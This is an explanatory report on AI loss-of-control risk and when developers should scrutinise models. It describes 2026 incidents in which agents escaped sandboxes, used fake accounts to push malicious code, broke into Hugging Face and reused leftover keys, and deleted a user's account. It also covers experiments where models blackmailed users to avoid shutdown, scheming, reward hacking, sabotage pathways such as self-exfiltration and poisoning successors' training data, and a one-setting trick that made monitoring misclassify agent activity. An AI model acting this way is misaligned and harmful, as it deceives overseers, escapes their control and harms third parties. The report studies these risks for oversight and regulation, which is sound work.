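A later Anthropic test, called Siren, gave models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that clear rules about the sandbox reduced how often models left it by 68% to 96%. However, the newest models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios,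 compared with 29% to 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know how much of the improvement comes from the models recognizing a possible test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being in a test.

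The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Google and Meta also supplied internal models for the METR study that documented the 44 cases, and the cases came from all the major AI companies. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes or tried to cover their tracks.

### Were these mainly security failures?

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety-critical systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet, but OpenAI's agents could reach a service for downloading software. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also sees the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment problems, in which long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

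Better security would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Anthropic has since added a system that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains.

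But models behaved very differently in the same surroundings, which security doesn't explain. In Anthropic's recreation, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs, about a seventh of Mythos 5's rate. The British institute's internet connection was also deliberate. Isolation has limited use after testing, because many agents need access to the internet and their users' accounts for their work. Both barriers matter, and an examiner who approved a model because its sandbox was secure would know little about how it would behave outside one.

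### What would have made it a catastrophe?

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, partly because of what the models happened to attack. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agents could have caused a disaster there without intending to. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things", but Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account while looking for a hidden name. An equally careless deletion in a hospital's medication records could kill someone.

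The harm would also have had to spread further. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies that check new software in closed environments. PyPI removed the package within an hour. A malicious change to software that thousands of businesses already use would have had a much larger effect. The agents at Hugging Face had gained the ability to alter its private source code, and one opened a draft change, but the change never reached the live system.

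The agents could have done more damage in a longer attack. They were on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them, although Hugging Face had cut them off after three days in its live systems. Defenders can also lose time for unexpected reasons. When Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse the attack, commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it used a Chinese model on its own computers.

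OpenAI could still end the attack because the agents ran on its own machines. An agent that had copied its model elsewhere would have been much harder to stop. But even agents that don't copy their model can leave something dangerous behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the company's systems, and used them to regain administrator access.

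## How could a model that works against its developers cause a catastrophe?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test set by their developer. Researchers have worried for much longer about a model that develops its own aim and treats its developers as an obstacle. An accident of this kind could be much harder to contain, because a capable model might try to spread. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but as Carlsmith pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), it isn't trying to spread.

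The argument leads from an unintended aim to a catastrophe in four steps:

1. Training gives a model an aim that its developers did not intend.
2. Resources and freedom from correction would help the model achieve that aim, so it seeks both.
3. The model understands that people are watching it, and behaves well while they do.
4. It acts against them when the stakes are high, and they cannot stop it or undo the result.

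Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a longer version with six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at work such as science or military strategy; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) they will find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look attractive to use; (4) some of these systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, which gave about 5% for all six together. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

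Estimates built this way change a lot when the probability of each premise changes slightly. If each of the six premises had a 60% chance, the whole argument would have a chance of about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. The overall figure is therefore less useful than the reasons for and against each premise.

### Does training produce unintended aims?

Reward hacking is one possible source of unintended aims. Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who doubts the wider argument, gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Agents can also learn the wrong aim from a sensible reward. One learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

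Thorstad replies that such cases often involve very simple systems, while a language model has learned from writing on nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that no known case of a mislearned aim comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

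What a model says in a short conversation is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. Thorstad's paper dates from June 2026, and the incidents that companies disclosed that summer weaken this part of his reply. Both Claude Mythos 5 and the agents at Hugging Face had recognised that such attacks were wrong but carried them out anyway. But these models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so the incidents don't show that training had produced a lasting aim of the model's own.

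A model might also fail without having any steady aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that stays the same from run to run, like that of a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Variance is the part that changes unpredictably. In the usual squared-error form, the share of error that comes from variance is

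variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that consistently pursued the wrong aim would score close to 0, and one whose failures had no pattern would score close to 1. Larger models scored higher in some experiments and lower in others, so Hägele and colleagues doubt that size alone will make errors coherent. They expect AI to cause occasional industrial accidents by misbehaving unpredictably, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

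Incoherence would make a long plan harder to complete. A model that carries out each step of a 50-step plan correctly 90% of the time will complete the plan about once in 200 attempts. But at 99% per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time, and a single act of sabotage may need only a few steps. The measure also doesn't account for purpose, so a model that did a task properly 99 times and deliberately sabotaged it once would count as almost entirely incoherent.

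### Would a wrong aim make a model seek power?

Agents with very different final aims may find the same means useful, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so staying on would help it with almost any errand. Money, information and computing power are also useful for many purposes. A model that aims to make paperclips also has a reason to resist retraining, because a version with different aims would probably make fewer paperclips.

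Thorstad objects that an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The amount of power also matters, since most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. A model that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to care so little about humanity's loss of control, or so much about something else, that it accepted this loss.

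This objection exposes a gap in the argument. Examples of odd or mistaken aims could fill it only if those aims also displaced nearly everything else a model has learned to value.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and always takes the option with the best expected result by its own standards. He treats the agent's aims as unknown by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome. For example, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between two. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will take the second door two times out of three. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, it will do so 99 times out of 100. An observer can therefore predict the agent's choice quite well without knowing its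 aims, as long as one option offers much more power than the other.

But Tarsney also proves that options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's aims may be unable to say whether owning a bank or a newspaper would give it more power, and so cannot predict which it would choose. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may be little help in predicting what agents will do unless they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. No current agent is close to that, so the argument is strongest for future systems, about which there is the least evidence.

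Training strongly favours some aims over others, so a theorem about aims drawn at random cannot show whether training favours safe ones. Tarsney himself is unsure how hard it will be to remove undesirable tendencies.

### Would the model behave well while people were watching?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He calls such a model a schemer. It would resemble a politician who pretends to care about a voter's favourite cause until after the election. A schemer would need to understand how its developers train it, have an aim beyond its current task, and expect good performance to serve that aim.

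Carlsmith is concerned mainly because so many different aims could lead a model to scheme. A model aiming to amass money and one aiming to prove theorems for centuries might both have reason to perform well until they had more freedom. Far fewer aims would make a model perform well for the reasons its developers intended. Training that rewards only performance might produce either a scheming model or one that performs well for the intended reasons.

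He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. The estimate assumes that developers used standard methods, first training the model on large amounts of data and then rewarding it according to human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. The 25% is not the chance of a catastrophe, since a schemer might never get an opportunity to do harm.

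Carlsmith also gives reasons why scheming may be less likely. Training continues to adjust a model even when it performs well, so it might change the aim that the model was trying to protect. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which may lower performance, and training tends to remove whatever lowers performance. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide an aim that lowers its reward, so training will work against that aim. He thinks developers might reduce the risk in fairly simple ways, such as training models on shorter tasks.

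An honest model and a schemer would both behave well in a test, so a pass is reassuring only to the extent that schemers are less likely to pass. Suppose an examiner starts with Carlsmith's 25% chance of scheming, and that honest models pass a certain test 95% of the time and schemers 90% of the time. A pass would lower the chance of scheming only to 24%. If schemers passed just 20% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 7%.

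### Would it act when the stakes were high?

Researchers have seen models act against the people they work for, but mostly in invented situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down in some experimental scenarios. Their 2026 follow-up, also based on simulations, described leading models that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments are good evidence that models can act covertly when a scenario gives them a reason to, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real workplace. METR put little weight on demonstrations of this kind when it assessed the major AI companies.

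Seizing control from humanity would also take far greater abilities than blackmailing one employee. But Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2024 that the decisive failure could come well before models had those abilities. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, he agreed that most of the direct danger of a takeover comes from models more intelligent than people. However, he expected developers to hand most alignment research, the work of making models pursue the right aims, to models at about the time they reach human level. A misaligned model could then distort the research meant to find its own flaws, and its developers might rely on the false results when they built a far more powerful successor.

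The model would still need to make a good plan, follow it consistently across many separate copies of itself, understand where it was working and avoid arousing suspicion. A model that fails in the incoherent way Hägele and colleagues describe would have difficulty doing all of this. But Hubinger's argument about timing is persuasive. If developers wait for superintelligence before they look for sabotage, they may have to rely on research that an earlier model has corrupted.

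### Eight pathways to later harm

Anthropic treats sabotage as a separate threat model. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as an AI model using its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The model might do this because it has a dangerous goal, either always or only in some situations. The definition also covers innocent mistakes in high-stakes work.

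Anthropic lists eight pathways, and its August report uses slightly different names for them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, sorts them into four pairs. The table below also gives Anthropic's February judgement of how often a model would have to act and how difficult its hardest action would be.

| Group | What the model would do | How often | Difficulty |
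|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening safety research | Do slightly poor work on many safety projects | Often | Low |
| Weakening safety research | Corrupt a few important experiments or systems | Rarely | High |
| Influencing later models | Leave weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rarely | High |
| Influencing later models | Put harmful material in later models' training data | Moderately often | Moderate |
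| Running outside control | Copy itself to outside computers and keep operating there | Rarely | High |
| Running outside control | Run unmonitored inside the company for a long period | Moderately often | High |
| Interfering with others | Sabotage research at other AI developers | Varies | Varies |
| Interfering with others | Distort the information that reaches government decision-makers | Often | Moderate |

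Anthropic chose these outcomes because each could create the conditions for a later catastrophe, though none would kill large numbers of people by itself. If an act of sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the expected harm would grow by half, even though nobody would notice any damage that day.

A model could weaken safety research only if its developer relied on it heavily for that research. In February, Anthropic thought a model's deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a given experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all the critical work. It expected that protection to weaken as it automated more of that work. Honest research also contains bugs and false leads, so the company might not discover the problem until a safeguard it relied on failed.

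To influence its successors, a model would need access to the company's code or training data. Changing a successor's goals would take far more altered data than the model could produce in one session, so it would have to act repeatedly without anyone noticing a pattern. The effects would appear in a different model, possibly only in unusual circumstances, and perhaps after the company had stopped using the model that caused them.

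A model running on outside computers would have to pay for computing power or steal it, while one hidden inside the company would need steady access to the company's computers. Either might do nothing harmful for a long time while it gathered resources. Anthropic judged that an escaped copy of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, could do relatively little damage and might run out of money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees no reason to assume the same of the more capable internal model Anthropic described in August.

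A model could interfere with other developers or with governments only if they depended on it. To distort government decisions, it would have to make many small interventions in conversations with officials and their advisers. Anthropic can see much less of what its models do for customers than of what they do for its own staff, so it might be slow to notice the interference. Bad policies also tend to have several plausible causes, so investigators might never trace one to an AI adviser.

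Anthropic acknowledges that nobody deeply understands the range of possible pathways, but thinks that the eight pathways it lists, and others that the same safeguards would address, account for the vast majority of the risk. But Mowshowitz thinks that a developer who prepares for eight listed dangers has learned little about how it would cope with one it did not expect. He points to OpenAI's agents, which disrupted the company's training process that summer without setting out to sabotage safety research. His criticism seems right. The list is a good guide to where a company should look, but weak evidence that little else could go wrong. The incidents had some effect on Anthropic too, since it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty.

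### METR's search for rogue deployments

One of these dangers is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole, including its internal use of AI, instead of waiting for one model's public release.

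METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means:** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
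- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** Companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which made it easier to see what they were doing.

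METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The finding about motive supports Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking. But it also means that an agent that doesn't seek power might start a rogue deployment to finish a task.

The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later fits this assessment fairly well, because the agents could not keep going once people acted against them. But METR's reassurance depends on a company actively looking for such activity, and OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings.

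METR acknowledges limits to its independence. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

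The companies had no right to approve the final report, though, and they saw a draft only a week before its planned publication. METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements and stands by its conclusions. These limits probably matter more for what the public can learn about each company than for the overall finding, which was unflattering to the four that stayed. The finding also applies only to agents in use in February and March 2026. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to shut down, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

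## Which pathways justify scrutiny before release, and at which stage?

Checking a model before anyone uses it is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* exceeds the cost of the check, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the check would prevent it, *L* is the size of the loss, and *r* is the share of that loss that people could avert afterwards. A coding agent that brings down a cloud service and a model that copies itself onto outside computers differ in all four quantities, so they may need different checks at different times.

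The table compares five accident pathways. All of its ratings are judgements, because none of these pathways has yet led to a catastrophe.

| Pathway | Severity | Speed | Chance of correction afterwards | Detectability in advance | When a check must occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction in a critical system | Usually one service or region, possibly many deaths | Minutes to hours | Good where a backup works | Moderate | Before the system starts work in that setting |
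| Harm across many systems | National or wider | Minutes for a cascade, years for gradual dependence | Moderate, and worse as backups disappear | Low in tests of one model | Before companies connect the systems, and regularly afterwards |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Small so far, high in a hospital or power grid | Hours to days | Good while the agents run on the developer's machines | Moderate | Before training or testing with powerful tools |
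| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Little at first, possibly extreme later | Months to years | Poor, because people may never notice | Low | Before internal deployment |
| Autonomous operation outside control | Possibly permanent | Hours to escape, perhaps much longer to do harm | Very poor once copies run elsewhere | Low to moderate | During training, before the model has a way out |

Invented figures can illustrate how the ratings combine. Suppose a malfunction has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion outage, engineers could avert 90% of the loss by restoring the old settings, and scrutiny has a 30% chance of preventing the outage. Scrutiny would reduce the expected loss by $15 million. Now suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of escaping and causing $1 trillion in damage, people could avert only 10% of the loss, and scrutiny has a 20% chance of preventing the escape. Scrutiny would reduce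 the expected loss by $180 million, 12 times as much, even though the accident is 50 times less likely. The ranking would reverse if the chance of a damaging escape were below about one in 12,000, and nobody can estimate that chance well enough to rule out a reversal.

Reckless pursuit of a task has the best evidence for *p*, since several companies' models behaved this way in 2026. Autonomous operation outside control probably has the lowest *r*. Checking a model's isolation can address both, because an agent that breaks out to cheat on a test uses the kind of exit that another agent would need to copy itself. Isolation is therefore probably the most valuable thing to examine early. Sabotage could cause just as large a loss, but a model that hides its aims may pass a test of its behaviour, so examiners would probably learn more by asking what the model could damage and who would notice.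 Malfunctions in critical systems also justify a check, but engineers who know the particular plant or hospital are better placed to do it than general model testers.

### Why withdrawing a model may come too late

The value of *r* depends on what a developer can still do after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the options for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service. The developer can block certain users, limit the number of requests, restrict particular abilities, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, and could, for example, stop an agent from using outside software while still letting doctors ask it questions.

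Companies have withdrawn models quickly. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it invented facts. Few products depended on either model by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that many products rely on, because a sudden shutdown could break customers' software, send them to a less careful competitor, and in some industries cause deaths. They recommend arranging fallback systems in advance and writing exceptions into service contracts, which might otherwise pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model.

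One of their imagined cases shows how much a company would have to prepare. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. At 1 a.m., about 15% of answers become unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who keep getting the strange answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down. The team discovers only later that the model was responsible.

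The imagined company had an automatic trigger, staff on duty all night and a junior manager with the authority to act, and it still took hours. OpenAI took much longer in July 2026. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that after Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and carried on until July 19.

Response time limits what any correction can achieve. If damage builds up evenly over a period *T*, and people need a time *t* to stop it, the share of the loss they can avert is

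*r* = 1 − *t* / *T*.

A team that needs 30 minutes to stop a fault would avert nearly all the damage from one that would otherwise run for a month, but only a third of the damage from one that would run for 45 minutes, as Knight Capital's did. O'Brien and colleagues therefore point to automatic shut-offs, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. But a trigger that is too sensitive will interrupt the service unnecessarily, and staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms.

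No response is fast enough once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because nobody could enforce its restrictions on them. A developer also loses control if someone steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British policy.

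Publishing weights has benefits that are just as hard to take away, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack with a model on its own computers. But a company that keeps its weights can start with a few customers and stop if something goes wrong. It can't take back weights it has published, so it seems reasonable to demand considerably stronger evidence before publication than before a release the developer can reverse.

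### Harm can begin before release

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get, and may do especially valuable work such as automating AI research. A model can therefore have its broadest permissions before release, when outsiders know least about it.

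*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025, before the incidents of 2026. It warned that an internal agent might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's computers or persuade people to support it, and that some of this could happen even during training. A test just before public release would come too late to catch any of it. The essay compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

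The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). It wrote that AI's rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, with "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It plans to work with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

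Dangerous tests need their own safety checks, because a test can cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. The AI Security Institute learned this from its own mistake. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests after agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October 1, the institute had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It then resumed most of its testing.

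A model is difficult to judge while it is still in training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when developers will find them hardest to identify. At that stage, examiners can learn more from the model's surroundings than from the model itself. They can ask whether it can reach the internet, whether anyone is watching it and who has the authority to stop the training run.

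OpenAI now divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it cannot yet be confident the model is aligned. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to real work, its alignment and the controls on the wider system matter more. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

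OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for documentation before the release stage. It proposes that developers be required to set out their safety evidence in a structured form before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. OpenAI regards full safety cases for training as a goal it has not yet reached.

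The American government recommends something similar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the country's standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should start or resume a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that companies should design their controls assuming that agents will often find mistakes in them.

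These recommendations fit what went wrong in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue even though agents were probing the company's network. But senior leaders usually also want a valuable training run to continue. A check during training would be more convincing if someone with less stake in the result could also stop the run.

A review before external release is still useful for asking how customers will use a model, what they will do if the developer withdraws it, and how quickly the developer could restrict it. But it comes too late to prevent a model from sabotaging its developer's research or escaping during training.

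### Reviewing a company instead of one model

A company may have dozens of models in training or internal use, and few may ever reach customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want regulation to apply to large developers as a whole. Such a law might cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever models it builds.

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, illustrates the difficulty of choosing which models to scrutinize. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly below the limit, but it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Both models also did better when given more computing power to answer a question, which the bill's measure did not count. Companies could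 also deliberately keep a model just under a limit.

Some dangers also come from a company's own systems, so tests of the model would not reveal them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR found that changing one setting made the company's software misclassify an agent's activity, so that anyone was much less likely to monitor it. An outsider who could only query the model over the internet could not have found this flaw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the example to argue that evaluators need to work inside companies with access like an employee's.

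Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would examine monitoring, internal agents' permissions, and the models' alignment. METR also prefers to assess companies periodically, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing a single model when it reaches the public. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

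Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified to carry out company reviews, and that these organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release. They expect the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks. That seems likely for sabotage and rogue deployments, which depend heavily on a company's internal controls. It is less clear for malfunctions, because a hospital that knows a developer monitors its own agents well still learns little about whether a model will misread a patient's records.

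A periodic review can also come too late. If a laboratory introduces a new version every two weeks, a review every three months would cover six or seven versions, most of which staff would already have used. Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use is safe. Using both would cover more than either alone, since a report can address a sudden change and a regular review of the company can find a weakness that affects every model.

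### What a check of one model misses

Checking a single model helps least when the danger comes from how people and organisations use many models. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests before release may miss harmful interactions with other systems and harms that take time to develop. They are also unsure whether withdrawing a model would help with slow social harms. For example, if the electricity company described earlier withdrew its AI system after ten years, the company itself would cause a blackout.

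An electricity regulator could do more about this than an AI examiner. It could require the company to practise running the grid without AI and report the results. A hospital regulator could require wards to practise working without their AI systems. These rules would also help if a storm or an ordinary software fault disabled the system, so their value depends less on estimates of the danger from AI.

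In October 2026 the UK was exploring stronger legislation to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, and was working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that CISA could monitor how frontier AI affects the ten most vulnerable of America's critical national functions.

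Interacting agents need a different kind of monitoring, because a failure can spread through several companies while each developer may see only its own agents. Incident reports from all of these companies could help measure the danger. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 1,000 agent failures in a year and finds that earlier failures caused 200 of them, so that each failure led to 0.2 more on average. If earlier failures caused 600 out of 1,000 the next year, that figure would have risen to 0.6, and the average cascade would have doubled from 1.25 failures to 2.5. Testing a single model could not reveal this change. The estimate would be too low if companies did not report some of the links between failures.

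The value of such reports depends on what companies have to include. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise their operator's limits or oversight. The agencies also ask for reports of near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. This definition works well for an agent that breaks out of a test. But it would probably exclude an unintentional error that passes from one agent to another, and would certainly exclude the gradual loss of skills among a company's staff. If companies had to report only control incidents, their reports could show steady improvement while dependence on AI grew worse.

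### Would early checks push risky work out of sight?

Checks during development could encourage companies to hide their work, which might leave examiners knowing less than they did before the checks were introduced. A company that needed approval before using a model internally might call the model an experiment, divide one training run into several or move the work to another country.

Checking models only before external release creates a similar incentive, because a company can avoid the check by keeping its best model to itself. That could be worse for the public, which would bear some of the model's risk without knowing it existed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raises a similar objection to secret development.

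A developer can avoid a rule based on a technical limit by keeping its model below that limit, but it would find it much harder to hide billions of dollars of spending on chips and research staff. This is another argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, although a rule based on spending would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Voluntary checks have a different weakness. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that lets evaluators in risks reputational damage and legal trouble over what they find, while a company that refuses avoids both. Companies might decline to take part or allow less access. Those that do take part can also choose favourable terms. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already had a business partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going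 rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing. Unannounced visits, which Charnock and colleagues list as an option, would make it harder for developers to hide problems before evaluators arrive. A single country's power is limited, though. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British hospitals, but it could not inspect a training run in California without American cooperation.

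The objection is strongest against a rule that requires official approval for every training run. Developers carry out so many runs that officials would soon have to rely on whatever the developers chose to disclose. The objection is weaker against a requirement to isolate dangerous tests, report escapes and let evaluators see the records, because a company could comply without stopping its research. The company would still have some reason to hide an embarrassing incident, so protecting whistleblowers would help. Hundreds of agents can break out of a test without any outsider noticing, but keeping every employee quiet about it is much harder.

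## How does a threat model determine what a developer must show?

An examiner with full access to a company's records still has to know what to look for. Proof that a model rarely misreads medical records is useful to a hospital, but not to someone judging whether the model could copy itself out of the company. A threat model sets out the steps that lead to a particular harm, so the examiner can see where someone could stop it and what evidence would show whether they can.

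Suppose a developer wants to run coding agents on an internal network that also holds the model's weights. An examiner could get from a threat model to evidence in five steps:

1. Name the unacceptable outcome. In this case, it is a copy of the model on computers that the developer doesn't control.
2. Trace the pathway. An agent tries to copy the weights, finds a connection to the outside and sends them to another computer.
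3. Identify the barriers. The developer isolates the network from the internet, and a monitoring system checks what the agents do and blocks suspicious transfers.
4. State the claim that each barrier must satisfy. For monitoring, it might be that the system blocks at least nine in ten attempts to send out the weights, even when the agent has already got past the isolation.
5. Choose the evidence for each claim and decide how much risk may remain. A red team could play the part of the agent, and the developer might have to show that it expects no more than one escape in 100 years.

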